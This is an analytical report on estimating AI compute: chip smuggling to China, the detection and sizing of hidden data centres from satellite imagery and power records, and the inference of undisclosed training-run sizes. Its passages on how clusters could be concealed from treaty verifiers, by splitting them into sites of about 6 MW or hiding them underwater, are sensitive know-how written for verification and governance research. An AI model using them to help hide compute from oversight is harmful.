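Reporters counted more than 70 distributors in one investigation and nearly 100 shops in another, and both counts fall within the range for the number of vendors in 2024. Volume per vendor is far more uncertain, with a high end 59 times the low end. The reporters spoke to 25 of the distributors and 11 of the shops, and they mostly learned about the size of single orders, such as 200 or 300 chips.

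The estimate also depends on how the simulation treats differences between vendors. The midpoints of the ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, or 120,000 chips in 2024. But a few very large vendors would raise the average to about 2,700 chips and the total to 200,000. If the model drew a separate volume for each vendor, nearly every run would include some large ones, and the total would stay close to 200,000. If it drew one volume and applied it to all of them, most runs would fall below 200,000 and a few would be far above it. Epoch AI considers the first spread of totals too narrow and the second too wide, so in its model good and bad years affect all vendors, but each vendor's volume also varies independently.

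The formula can count chips twice. According to CNAS, most of the vendors journalists interviewed worked with several distributors. If vendors supply one another and the average chip passes through two of them, adding up every vendor's sales gives twice the actual number of chips.

The 82% share could introduce the opposite error. Epoch AI chose a high figure partly because all the known diversion cases involved middlemen. But journalists would mostly find brokers even if many companies arranged their own imports, because only brokers have to advertise and talk to strangers. Reducing the share from 82% to 57% would raise the total by 44%.

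This route gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The diversion route's interval is 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### Combining the two routes

In each run of its simulation, Epoch AI averages one value from each route, giving diversion more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, this median is closer to the higher of the two routes' medians. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging raises the median and narrows the interval.

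For example, suppose each route gives 200,000, 500,000 or 1.1 million with equal probability, so the median of each is 500,000. Averaging the two routes gives nine equally likely results, from 200,000 to 1.1 million, with a median of 650,000. Each extreme has one chance in nine instead of one in three, because both routes must produce it.

The narrowing is justified only if the routes' errors are independent. The next table compares four ways of combining the routes. Apart from Epoch AI's published result, the figures are approximations made by fitting a lognormal distribution to each route. The two middle rows give diversion a weight of 60%, which nearly reproduces Epoch AI's result when the errors are independent.

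| Way of combining | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's average | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Average, if both routes err together | 600,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |
| Use one route or the other in each run | 590,000 | 190,000 to 1.9 million |
| Treat each route as independent evidence and multiply the probabilities | 600,000 | 270,000 to 1.3 million |

The choice of method barely affects the median, but it changes how confident an analyst can be about the extremes. Epoch AI writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000 H100e. The chance of a lower total is about 6% in its averaged distribution, but nearly 20% using the diversion method alone.

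The two estimates are unlikely to be fully independent. The overlap test found five cases in both of Epoch AI's tables, and the same few investigations shaped the inputs to both estimates. Both also assume a share of Blackwells among the chips, each worth about 2.5 H100e. If Epoch AI has overestimated that share, both totals are too high. But the number of vendors and the detection rate are largely unrelated, so the errors are probably not perfectly correlated either. An interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million is safer than the published one.

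Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, citing the Supermicro indictment, press reports of a brisk trade in B200s and the mix of GPUs missing from Megaspeed. This assumption also explains much of the gap between its estimate and ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips is 23% above the total it calculates from the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures, but its median in H100 equivalents is 47% above ChinaTalk's.

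The three estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI uses CNAS's ranges for vendors. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Writers also drop the ranges when they repeat such figures. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites "one estimate" of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. That could be Epoch AI's 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e with the unit changed to chips. Neither source's range appears beside the number.

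### How far to trust leaks, charges and denials

One well-reported deal can seem like several. In August 2024, Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* described a $120 million order by an electrical appliance company in eastern China for 300 servers with eight H100s each. CNAS uses this order as an example of press evidence and again as its case study, and Epoch AI lists it under both diversion and resale. The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and The Information all investigated the trade within about six weeks that summer. CNAS describes the press reports as independent. The reporters may well have worked separately, but they could have interviewed some of the same brokers.

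The order also shows how easily a dollar total can lead to a wrong chip count. The order works out at $50,000 per H100, far more than the $25,000 to $32,000 that Epoch AI gives as the normal price in 2024. An analyst who had only the total and divided it by the normal price would have estimated about 4,200 chips instead of 2,400. Epoch AI had to work from dollars when it used the Financial Times report of more than $1 billion in sales during the H20 ban. It assumed about $42,000 per chip, although in its own notes it puts black-market prices at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's.

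Sellers have a reason to exaggerate what they can supply. In WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, several Chinese companies claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, and one says it gets them from Malaysia. These offers do not prove that any chips were delivered. If the sales are real, some of the chips that reach Hong Kong go on to Russia, and an estimate of China's stock should subtract them.

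Other sources gain something from publicity. Hindenburg Research, which has alleged export-compliance failures at Supermicro, made its money by betting that the share prices of companies it criticised would fall. Officials who want tighter controls have a motive to leak large numbers, and competitors have a motive to plant damaging stories. There is no sign that anyone invented the main cases in these estimates, but details that somebody could check deserve more weight. For example, the broker behind the $120 million order said the order triggered an inspection by Nvidia staff, which Nvidia should have a record of.

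Criminal charges are stronger evidence than a broker's account because prosecutors expect to have to prove them, but they remain allegations until a court rules or a defendant pleads guilty. When Epoch AI published its estimate, it cited a plea deal for only one of its 12 cases, which involved 1,776 H100s. Six months later, a defendant in the Supermicro case pleaded guilty. The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed but weaker evidence of how many servers reached China, and another defendant still denies the charges.

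Nvidia long maintained that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. Grunewald writes that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years saying the same. The company has also argued that an illicit trade would be a burden on its business. These denials should lower an estimate only if Nvidia would have known about the smuggling. CNAS argues that it often would not, because its chips may pass through several layers of distributors, and because US law exposes exporters to criminal penalties only for wilful violations, which gives them little reason to investigate.

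A more recent report, Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), says that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. This makes it more likely that some restricted hardware reached China, though the link to the founder does not show that the chips came from Megaspeed's imports.

### Checks against trade records

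Researchers have found very few smuggled chips in shipment records that name the chips. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in all. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 per chip, the C4ADS shipments would be about 450 chips, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

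Adding 450 chips to Epoch AI's list of cases would raise its total by less than 2,000, so the findings from C4ADS do not change the estimate. They do show that some smuggled chips cross borders labeled with their real product names. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the trade. A search for chip names will miss servers described as computer parts, as in the Malaysian seizures.

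Totals for whole categories of goods capture more. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 94,000 chips at Megaspeed's average price, or roughly 130,000 H100e.

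Some of the gap may have innocent causes. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that import and export records never match exactly, partly because China records where goods were made and an exporting country records where it sends them. If a server is built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong, China would record an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

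The gap still makes a very small total harder to believe, because if the true figure were 200,000 H100e, 130,000 through one country would leave only 70,000 for every other route. It is weaker evidence about the median or the high end. Some of the servers may belong to cases that Epoch AI had already counted, including Supermicro's, so an analyst cannot simply add the two figures. Falsely described servers would not appear in the category.

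Epoch AI's later work on customs records offers a rougher check. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. Ten percent of the world total of 20.2 million H100e at the end of 2025 would be about 2 million. Legal imports and Chinese production account for about 1.2 million, which leaves 800,000 that could have been smuggled. But a share of 9% would leave 600,000, and a share of 11% would leave a million. The 10% figure also covers part of 2026, while the world total stops at the end of 2025.

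Nanos and colleagues describe a much larger trade in 2026. They estimate that at least $11 billion worth of servers passed through channels they consider suspicious. They note that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, more than most ordinary servers cost. At $400,000 for a server with eight Blackwells, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100e. The number of smuggled chips could be lower, because the total includes some ordinary servers and licensed H200s also began to reach China in August.

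They also report, partly from private data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If this figure refers to the power of whole data centres, it equals about 1.1 million H100e if all the chips are H100s, or 1.9 million if they are all B200s, which are more efficient. Adding 550,000 H100e for 2026 to Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 gives 1.2 million, near the bottom of that range. If the figure refers to the rated power of the chips alone, the range doubles and 1.2 million falls well below it.

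## Finding and sizing undisclosed clusters

To find an undisclosed cluster, analysts look for the building that houses it. They usually estimate the cluster's size from the building's power supply and cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which a large data centre normally needs outdoor equipment to remove.

### Inferring size from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group compiles its catalogue of AI data centres. Most leads come from company announcements, news reports and other databases. The researchers then check satellite images for banks of cooling fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land and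 buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Building area gives only a rough idea of a cluster's size, because some owners pack equipment much more tightly than others. It is more useful for catching mistakes in other estimates. When Epoch AI applied its formula for cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the result was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that area. The cooling equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

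Air-quality permits list the number of backup generators and the power of each. Many owners install enough generators to run the whole site, but some install much less, especially at the largest AI sites. Analysts can also use a leaked chip order to estimate how much power a site needs. The 2,400 H100s in the order described earlier would need about 3 megawatts (MW), so analysts would look for a small site.

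Cooling equipment shows what the owner has actually installed, whereas permits may describe plans that have since changed. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, then calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. According to a permit, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. At the industry's standard rate of 3 gallons a minute for every 4,396 watts of cooling, that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW.

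Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI could check its model against another figure, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit those comparison figures, so errors at new sites could be larger. It expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

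Permits are harder to get in many countries, so images matter more there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. In March 2026, one building had cooling towers but no water vapour above them, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully working. By May the fans were turning and there were cars outside. Spinning fans leave coloured smears in satellite images because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In August, three buildings were operating, with a combined 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI left out the campus's north zone because its cooling looked too weak for AI.

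### From megawatts to chips

To convert power into chips, analysts divide by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network:

chips = IT power / (rated power per chip × overhead)

Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.74 to account for overhead in many servers. An H100, rated at 700 watts, would then need about 1.2 kilowatts, and 10 MW of IT power would support about 8,200 of them. If the 10 MW also has to run the cooling, the number falls to between 5,900 and 6,800. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 10,000 H100s for 10 MW, which is somewhat high.

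The answer also depends on which chips the site uses. The table applies the same division to Epoch AI's figures for five sites, and to its projection for Google Omaha in the third quarter of 2028.

| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 4,800 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 7,900 |
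| Google Omaha | TPUs | 237 MW | 199,000 | 8,400 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 11,800 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 12,400 |
| Google Omaha, 2028 | TPUs | 395 MW | 904,000 | 22,900 |

At Stargate Abilene's ratio, 10 MW would run only about 5,000 B200s, but they would do the work of 12,400 H100s.

A wrong guess about the chips can therefore cause a larger error than a wrong estimate of the power. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. That is reasonable for a company that isn't hiding which chips it buys. But if Huawei had filled Horinger with smuggled Nvidia chips as efficient as those in Abilene, the site would hold about 210,000 H100e instead of 81,000, and the images might look the same.

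Efficiency also keeps improving. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite a growth rate of about 1.6 times a year for chip performance per watt, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found 1.34 times a year for the leading machines. At those rates, a 10 MW site built three years from now would have 2.4 to 4.1 times the computing power of one built today.

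Analysts who have electricity records instead of images need to estimate capacity from average consumption, which is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI. A site that uses 10 MW on average could therefore have a capacity of 12.5 to 17 MW.

### How much the lists miss

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* checked its dataset of about 500 machines against outside totals. The results suggest that the dataset covered 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in early 2025, though coverage varied widely by chip.

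| Chip | In the dataset | Estimated production | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 830,000 | 2.5 to 4.5 million | 18% to 33% |
| A100 | 234,000 | 1.5 to 3 million | 8% to 16% |
| AMD MI300 | 72,000 | 400,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | 95,000 | more than 4 million | under 4% |
| A800 and H800 | 2,000 | more than 200,000 | under 1.5% |
| H20 | 0 | 1 million | 0% |

The H100 percentages here are calculated from the counts in the table. The paper gives 20% to 37%, which does not quite match its own numbers.

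Google's chips are poorly covered because Google used them in its own data centres. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers, and publicity about one customer's cluster helps them attract others. Google had little to gain from announcing more than a few large systems. The researchers also searched for the H100, A100 and V100 by name, which may have raised coverage of those chips a little. The TPU percentage is uncertain because the production figure assumes that Google made as many TPUs in 2024 as it reportedly made in 2023.

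Coverage by owner was just as uneven. The dataset included 43% of the H100s Meta reportedly owned and 14% to 25% of Microsoft's, but under 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. For China, it contained 10% to 20% of the computing power estimated by the market research firm IDC in each year from 2020 to 2024. The researchers matched about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a plausible machine, but found official confirmation for only a third.

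An average coverage rate therefore gives poor estimates for any one owner. Dividing the dataset's 149,000 Meta H100s by 10% would give 1.5 million, but public reports put the total at 350,000. Dividing the dataset's 95,000 TPUs by 10% would give 950,000, less than a quarter of the estimated number. The remedy is to use a separate rate for each group, as with large and small shipments earlier, but this requires an outside total for each group.

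Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI's data-centre catalogue covered 15% of the world's 20.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% in September, across 86 sites, and at 46% as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The July figure is a share of all chips sold, while the later ones are shares of chips in operation, so part of the increase may come from the change in definition.

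Most of what is missing from Epoch AI's data centre catalogue is probably not secret. Epoch generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and it warns that many sites below 100 MW are missing and could add up to a lot of computing power. Even when it has measured a site well, it often does not know which company uses the chips.

### Detection by size

Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence on detection comes from a satellite-image classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

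Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total number of sites in the sample, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. By the method used earlier for the dies in Huawei's chips, finding every site in a random sample would put the 95% lower limit on the true detection rate at 74% for 10 sites, 86% for 20 and 94% for 50. The evidence on small sites is weaker still, because a classifier that could find half of them would miss four out of four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range, or slightly above it.

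Cooling equipment is a physical reason to expect clusters to become easier to spot at around this size. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

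But some large sites lack obvious cooling equipment too. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centres have no visible fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to chips, 20,000 Trainium2s would need about 17 MW. Epoch AI could recognise the buildings in Mississippi because it already knew Amazon's design. This method would not work for an owner whose buildings nobody had identified before.

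**False alarms.** Analysts have to check more buildings to find smaller clusters. *Compute at Scale* estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide (a 70% interval, and probably an undercount) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Below 0.1 MW, a cluster's power use is no different from that of millions of ordinary businesses.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report a false-alarm rate for the classifier, but even a low rate would matter. The next table assumes that 10 hidden AI clusters exist and that a search wrongly flags 1% of all other candidates. The detection rates are also invented.

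| Candidates | Detection rate | Hidden clusters found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 data centres above 10 MW | 100% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW | 50% | 5 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 1 million commercial buildings | 50% | 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

Investigators could visit 20 sites, but 10,000 visits to find five clusters would be impractical.

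A second test can remove many false alarms. Analysts could check the 305 flagged data centres against electricity records, looking for a high load that hardly changes between day and night. If 90% of the real clusters and 5% of the rest pass this test, four or five clusters and 15 false alarms remain. This calculation assumes that images and power records are independent, as Koopmanschap and Barten consider them to be. But their lists of look-alikes overlap, since hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have both large chillers and a steady load. If 100 of the 300 false alarms were buildings like these and passed both tests, about 110 false alarms would remain.

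Power records alone cannot distinguish even large AI clusters from other heavy electricity users. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some with capacities as high as 500 MW, and smelters and paper mills also run day and night. Obtaining the records also requires a utility's cooperation, and they miss any site that generates its own electricity.

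**Concealment.** Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can still find most clusters of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody is hiding them, and that detection weakens sharply below that size. If clusters are actively concealed, they think even those of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, although a cluster of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. The only upper limit they offer is the residual, on the order of a million chips.

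As they acknowledge, the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, which shows that clusters of that size can be detected but does not establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may do better. The conclusion about concealment has weaker support because it comes from reasoning about each detection method, not from tests on disguised sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect underwater data centres, and considers detecting them through heat, sound and visual surveillance.

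Because the 10 MW limit is on power, the amount of computing that could be hidden below it depends on the chips. Ten megawatts corresponds to about 4,800 H100e at Horinger's ratio of computing to power, 12,400 at Abilene's and 22,900 at the ratio projected for Omaha in 2028.

Some proposed agreements would require detecting much smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that would prohibit computing speeds above 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 5,000 and 50,000 H100e at 8-bit precision, respectively. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW. Another proposal would require monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100s, a number that needs about 20 kW.

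### Whether to look for data centres or track chips

Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onwards, because it cannot count on finding secret data centres. Their main reason is that a developer could train one model across several sites. One who needs 100,000 H100s could divide them among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 MW, which is in the range that Clymer's sample did not cover.

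However, dividing the chips among sites also gives searchers more chances to find one. If each of the 20 sites has an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With a 2% chance per site, it is 33%. The argument for tracking chips is therefore strongest if small sites are almost undetectable or if the same flaw in the search method hides all of them. A classifier that cannot recognise one building will probably miss 19 others of the same design.

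Scher and Thiergart also note that most data centres are irrelevant to an AI agreement. More than 80% of data-centre power goes to other kinds of computing, and some sites run classified government networks that no country would want foreigners to enter. The chip supply chain is much narrower, since fewer than 20 factories can make the necessary chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that as the clusters of concern get smaller, finding the buildings becomes harder, but tracking each chip from the factory does not become much harder.

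The main argument for searching for data centres is that a tracking system cannot register chips that have already disappeared. If tracking had begun at the end of 2025 and sales stayed at about 10 million H100e a year, chips sold before it began would still make up 40% of the total at the end of 2028. Owners would declare most of these, but smugglers and governments with secret projects would not declare theirs. The older chips would shrink as a share of the world's computing power, but someone could still use them to exceed a fixed limit on the size of a training run. If better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for dangerous systems, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, that limit would have to fall.

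A government can also use satellites without anyone's permission, whereas tracking chips requires cooperation from manufacturers, and from China's government if the system is to include Huawei's chips.

The disagreement is partly about how hard the other side will try to cheat. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and data centres, and that monitoring data centres alone may be enough for domestic regulation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate task from checking declared sites. To find them, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies, and regard satellite images as a less robust supplement. Someone who has worked at a site can identify it however small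 it is, but Baker and colleagues caution that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

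## Estimating undisclosed training runs and counting unreleased models

An analyst who has found a cluster still does not know which models its owner has trained on it. Analysts estimate the size of a training run from whatever the developer reveals about the model or the hardware.

### Two ways to calculate the size of a run

One method counts the arithmetic that the model needs:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

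Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count toward the number of operations.

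The other is the hardware formula given earlier: chips × peak speed × utilisation (the share of the peak achieved) × time.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for an analyst to try both methods. Its technical report, revised in February 2025, gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours for the main stage of training. The first method gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

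An H800 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports utilisation of about 39%, which gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is 12% more than the first method's estimate, probably because the factor of 6 leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in a text.

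An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the utilisation would have made a worse estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for H800s. For V3, that gives a range of 1.4 to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, most of which is too low.

A large mismatch between the two methods would need an explanation. If the chips could have done far more work than the parameters and tokens account for, they may have sat idle or repeated failed work, or the developer may have trained on more data than it reported. If they could have done less than the parameters and tokens require, some chips are missing from the account. For example, if DeepSeek had reported only 500,000 chip-hours for V3, chips running at full 16-bit speed would have supplied about half the arithmetic the model needed. V3 did much of its arithmetic at 8-bit precision,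 which doubles the peak speed, but the chips would still have needed to run at over 90% of that peak, far above what large runs achieve.

Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence because the same company supplies all the inputs and could choose false figures that fit together.

### What the published figures leave out

DeepSeek's total for V3 is 2.788 million chip-hours, including 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for final tuning. The total excludes the company's earlier research and experiments, as well as the later training that turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. Much of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

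Reinforcement learning is harder to measure from outside. The model generates its own attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token instead of six and uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The same chip-hours could therefore represent 20 times as much arithmetic at 20% utilisation as at 1%.

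Developers use more computing on experiments and abandoned models than on the training runs they report. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on computing for research and development. For the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the comparison spans the 12 months covered by their stock-market filings.

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
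|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2%. If DeepSeek divided its computing in similar proportions to these three companies, V3's 2.8 million chip-hours would imply 12 to 29 million chip-hours for all its R&D.

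### When the developer gives no inputs

Developers of leading models seldom publish parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A version from mid-2025 has 33 entries, of which Epoch AI grades nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Only one compute figure, for Inflection-2, comes directly from the developer's announcement.

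For some models whose training compute is undisclosed, Epoch AI estimates it from test scores. It takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve to show how their scores on a test rise with compute, and reads off the compute that matches the score of the model being estimated. It repeats this for several tests and uses the median estimate.

Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute was known, hiding each model's figure in turn and estimating it from the model's scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, an error large enough to put the model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

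The method also tends to overestimate the computing used to train newer models, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less training. Epoch AI therefore did not use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch also avoids the method for reasoning models, which get some of their performance from extra computing when they answer.

A developer's remarks about cost can help a little in estimating training compute. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used this to estimate that the training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

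### Estimates that disclosures later tested

In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. This figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

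Vladimir Nesov, who had published estimates for these models, replied to the post with a revision. The earlier estimate for the Opus 4 series was 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the first formula shows how the inputs changed:

| | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Implied FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Revised estimate | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

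Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from prices and profit margins, which also depend on how efficiently the company serves its users. Assuming lower efficiency made a smaller model fit the same prices. If the Opus 4 models are among those McCandlish meant, the original estimate was at least three times too high. But McCandlish said "most" models, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

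The statement cannot be used to check Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic released that model in 2025.

An earlier disclosure agrees less closely with outside estimates. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% as much training compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴. But Inflection-2.5's predecessor took 10²⁵ FLOP and performed worse, so Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much. If that assumption and Inflection's percentage are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate. Inflection may also have misjudged GPT-4's compute, since GPT-4 was a competitor's model and its compute was undisclosed.

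### What a stock of chips implies

If analysts know how many chips a developer can use, they can calculate the most training it could do. For 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 35% of their 16-bit peak, the total is

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Training at 8-bit precision could as much as double this amount. The next table applies the 16-bit calculation to estimates of the chips each developer uses, whether owned or rented, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

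| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Most runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 47 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 43 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 32 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 27 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 17 |

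These inputs vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed its own power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how this was converted into chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gave almost the same result for 2025, but 506,000 H100e instead of 384,000 for the end of 2024. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity in a memo for investors. For Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's hardware they receive.

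The last column gives upper limits. Actual numbers are much lower because most chips are used for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, which reduces its 47 possible runs to about 23. If only 9.6% of R&D computing went to final training runs, as in 2024, the number falls to about two.

The split between R&D and serving users varies by company. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025, drawn from press reports, are $4.1 billion for training and other R&D and about $2.7 billion for serving users, which puts R&D at about 60% of the total. A developer could quickly move chips between these uses, so the ceiling still matters for judging what it could do if it stopped serving customers.

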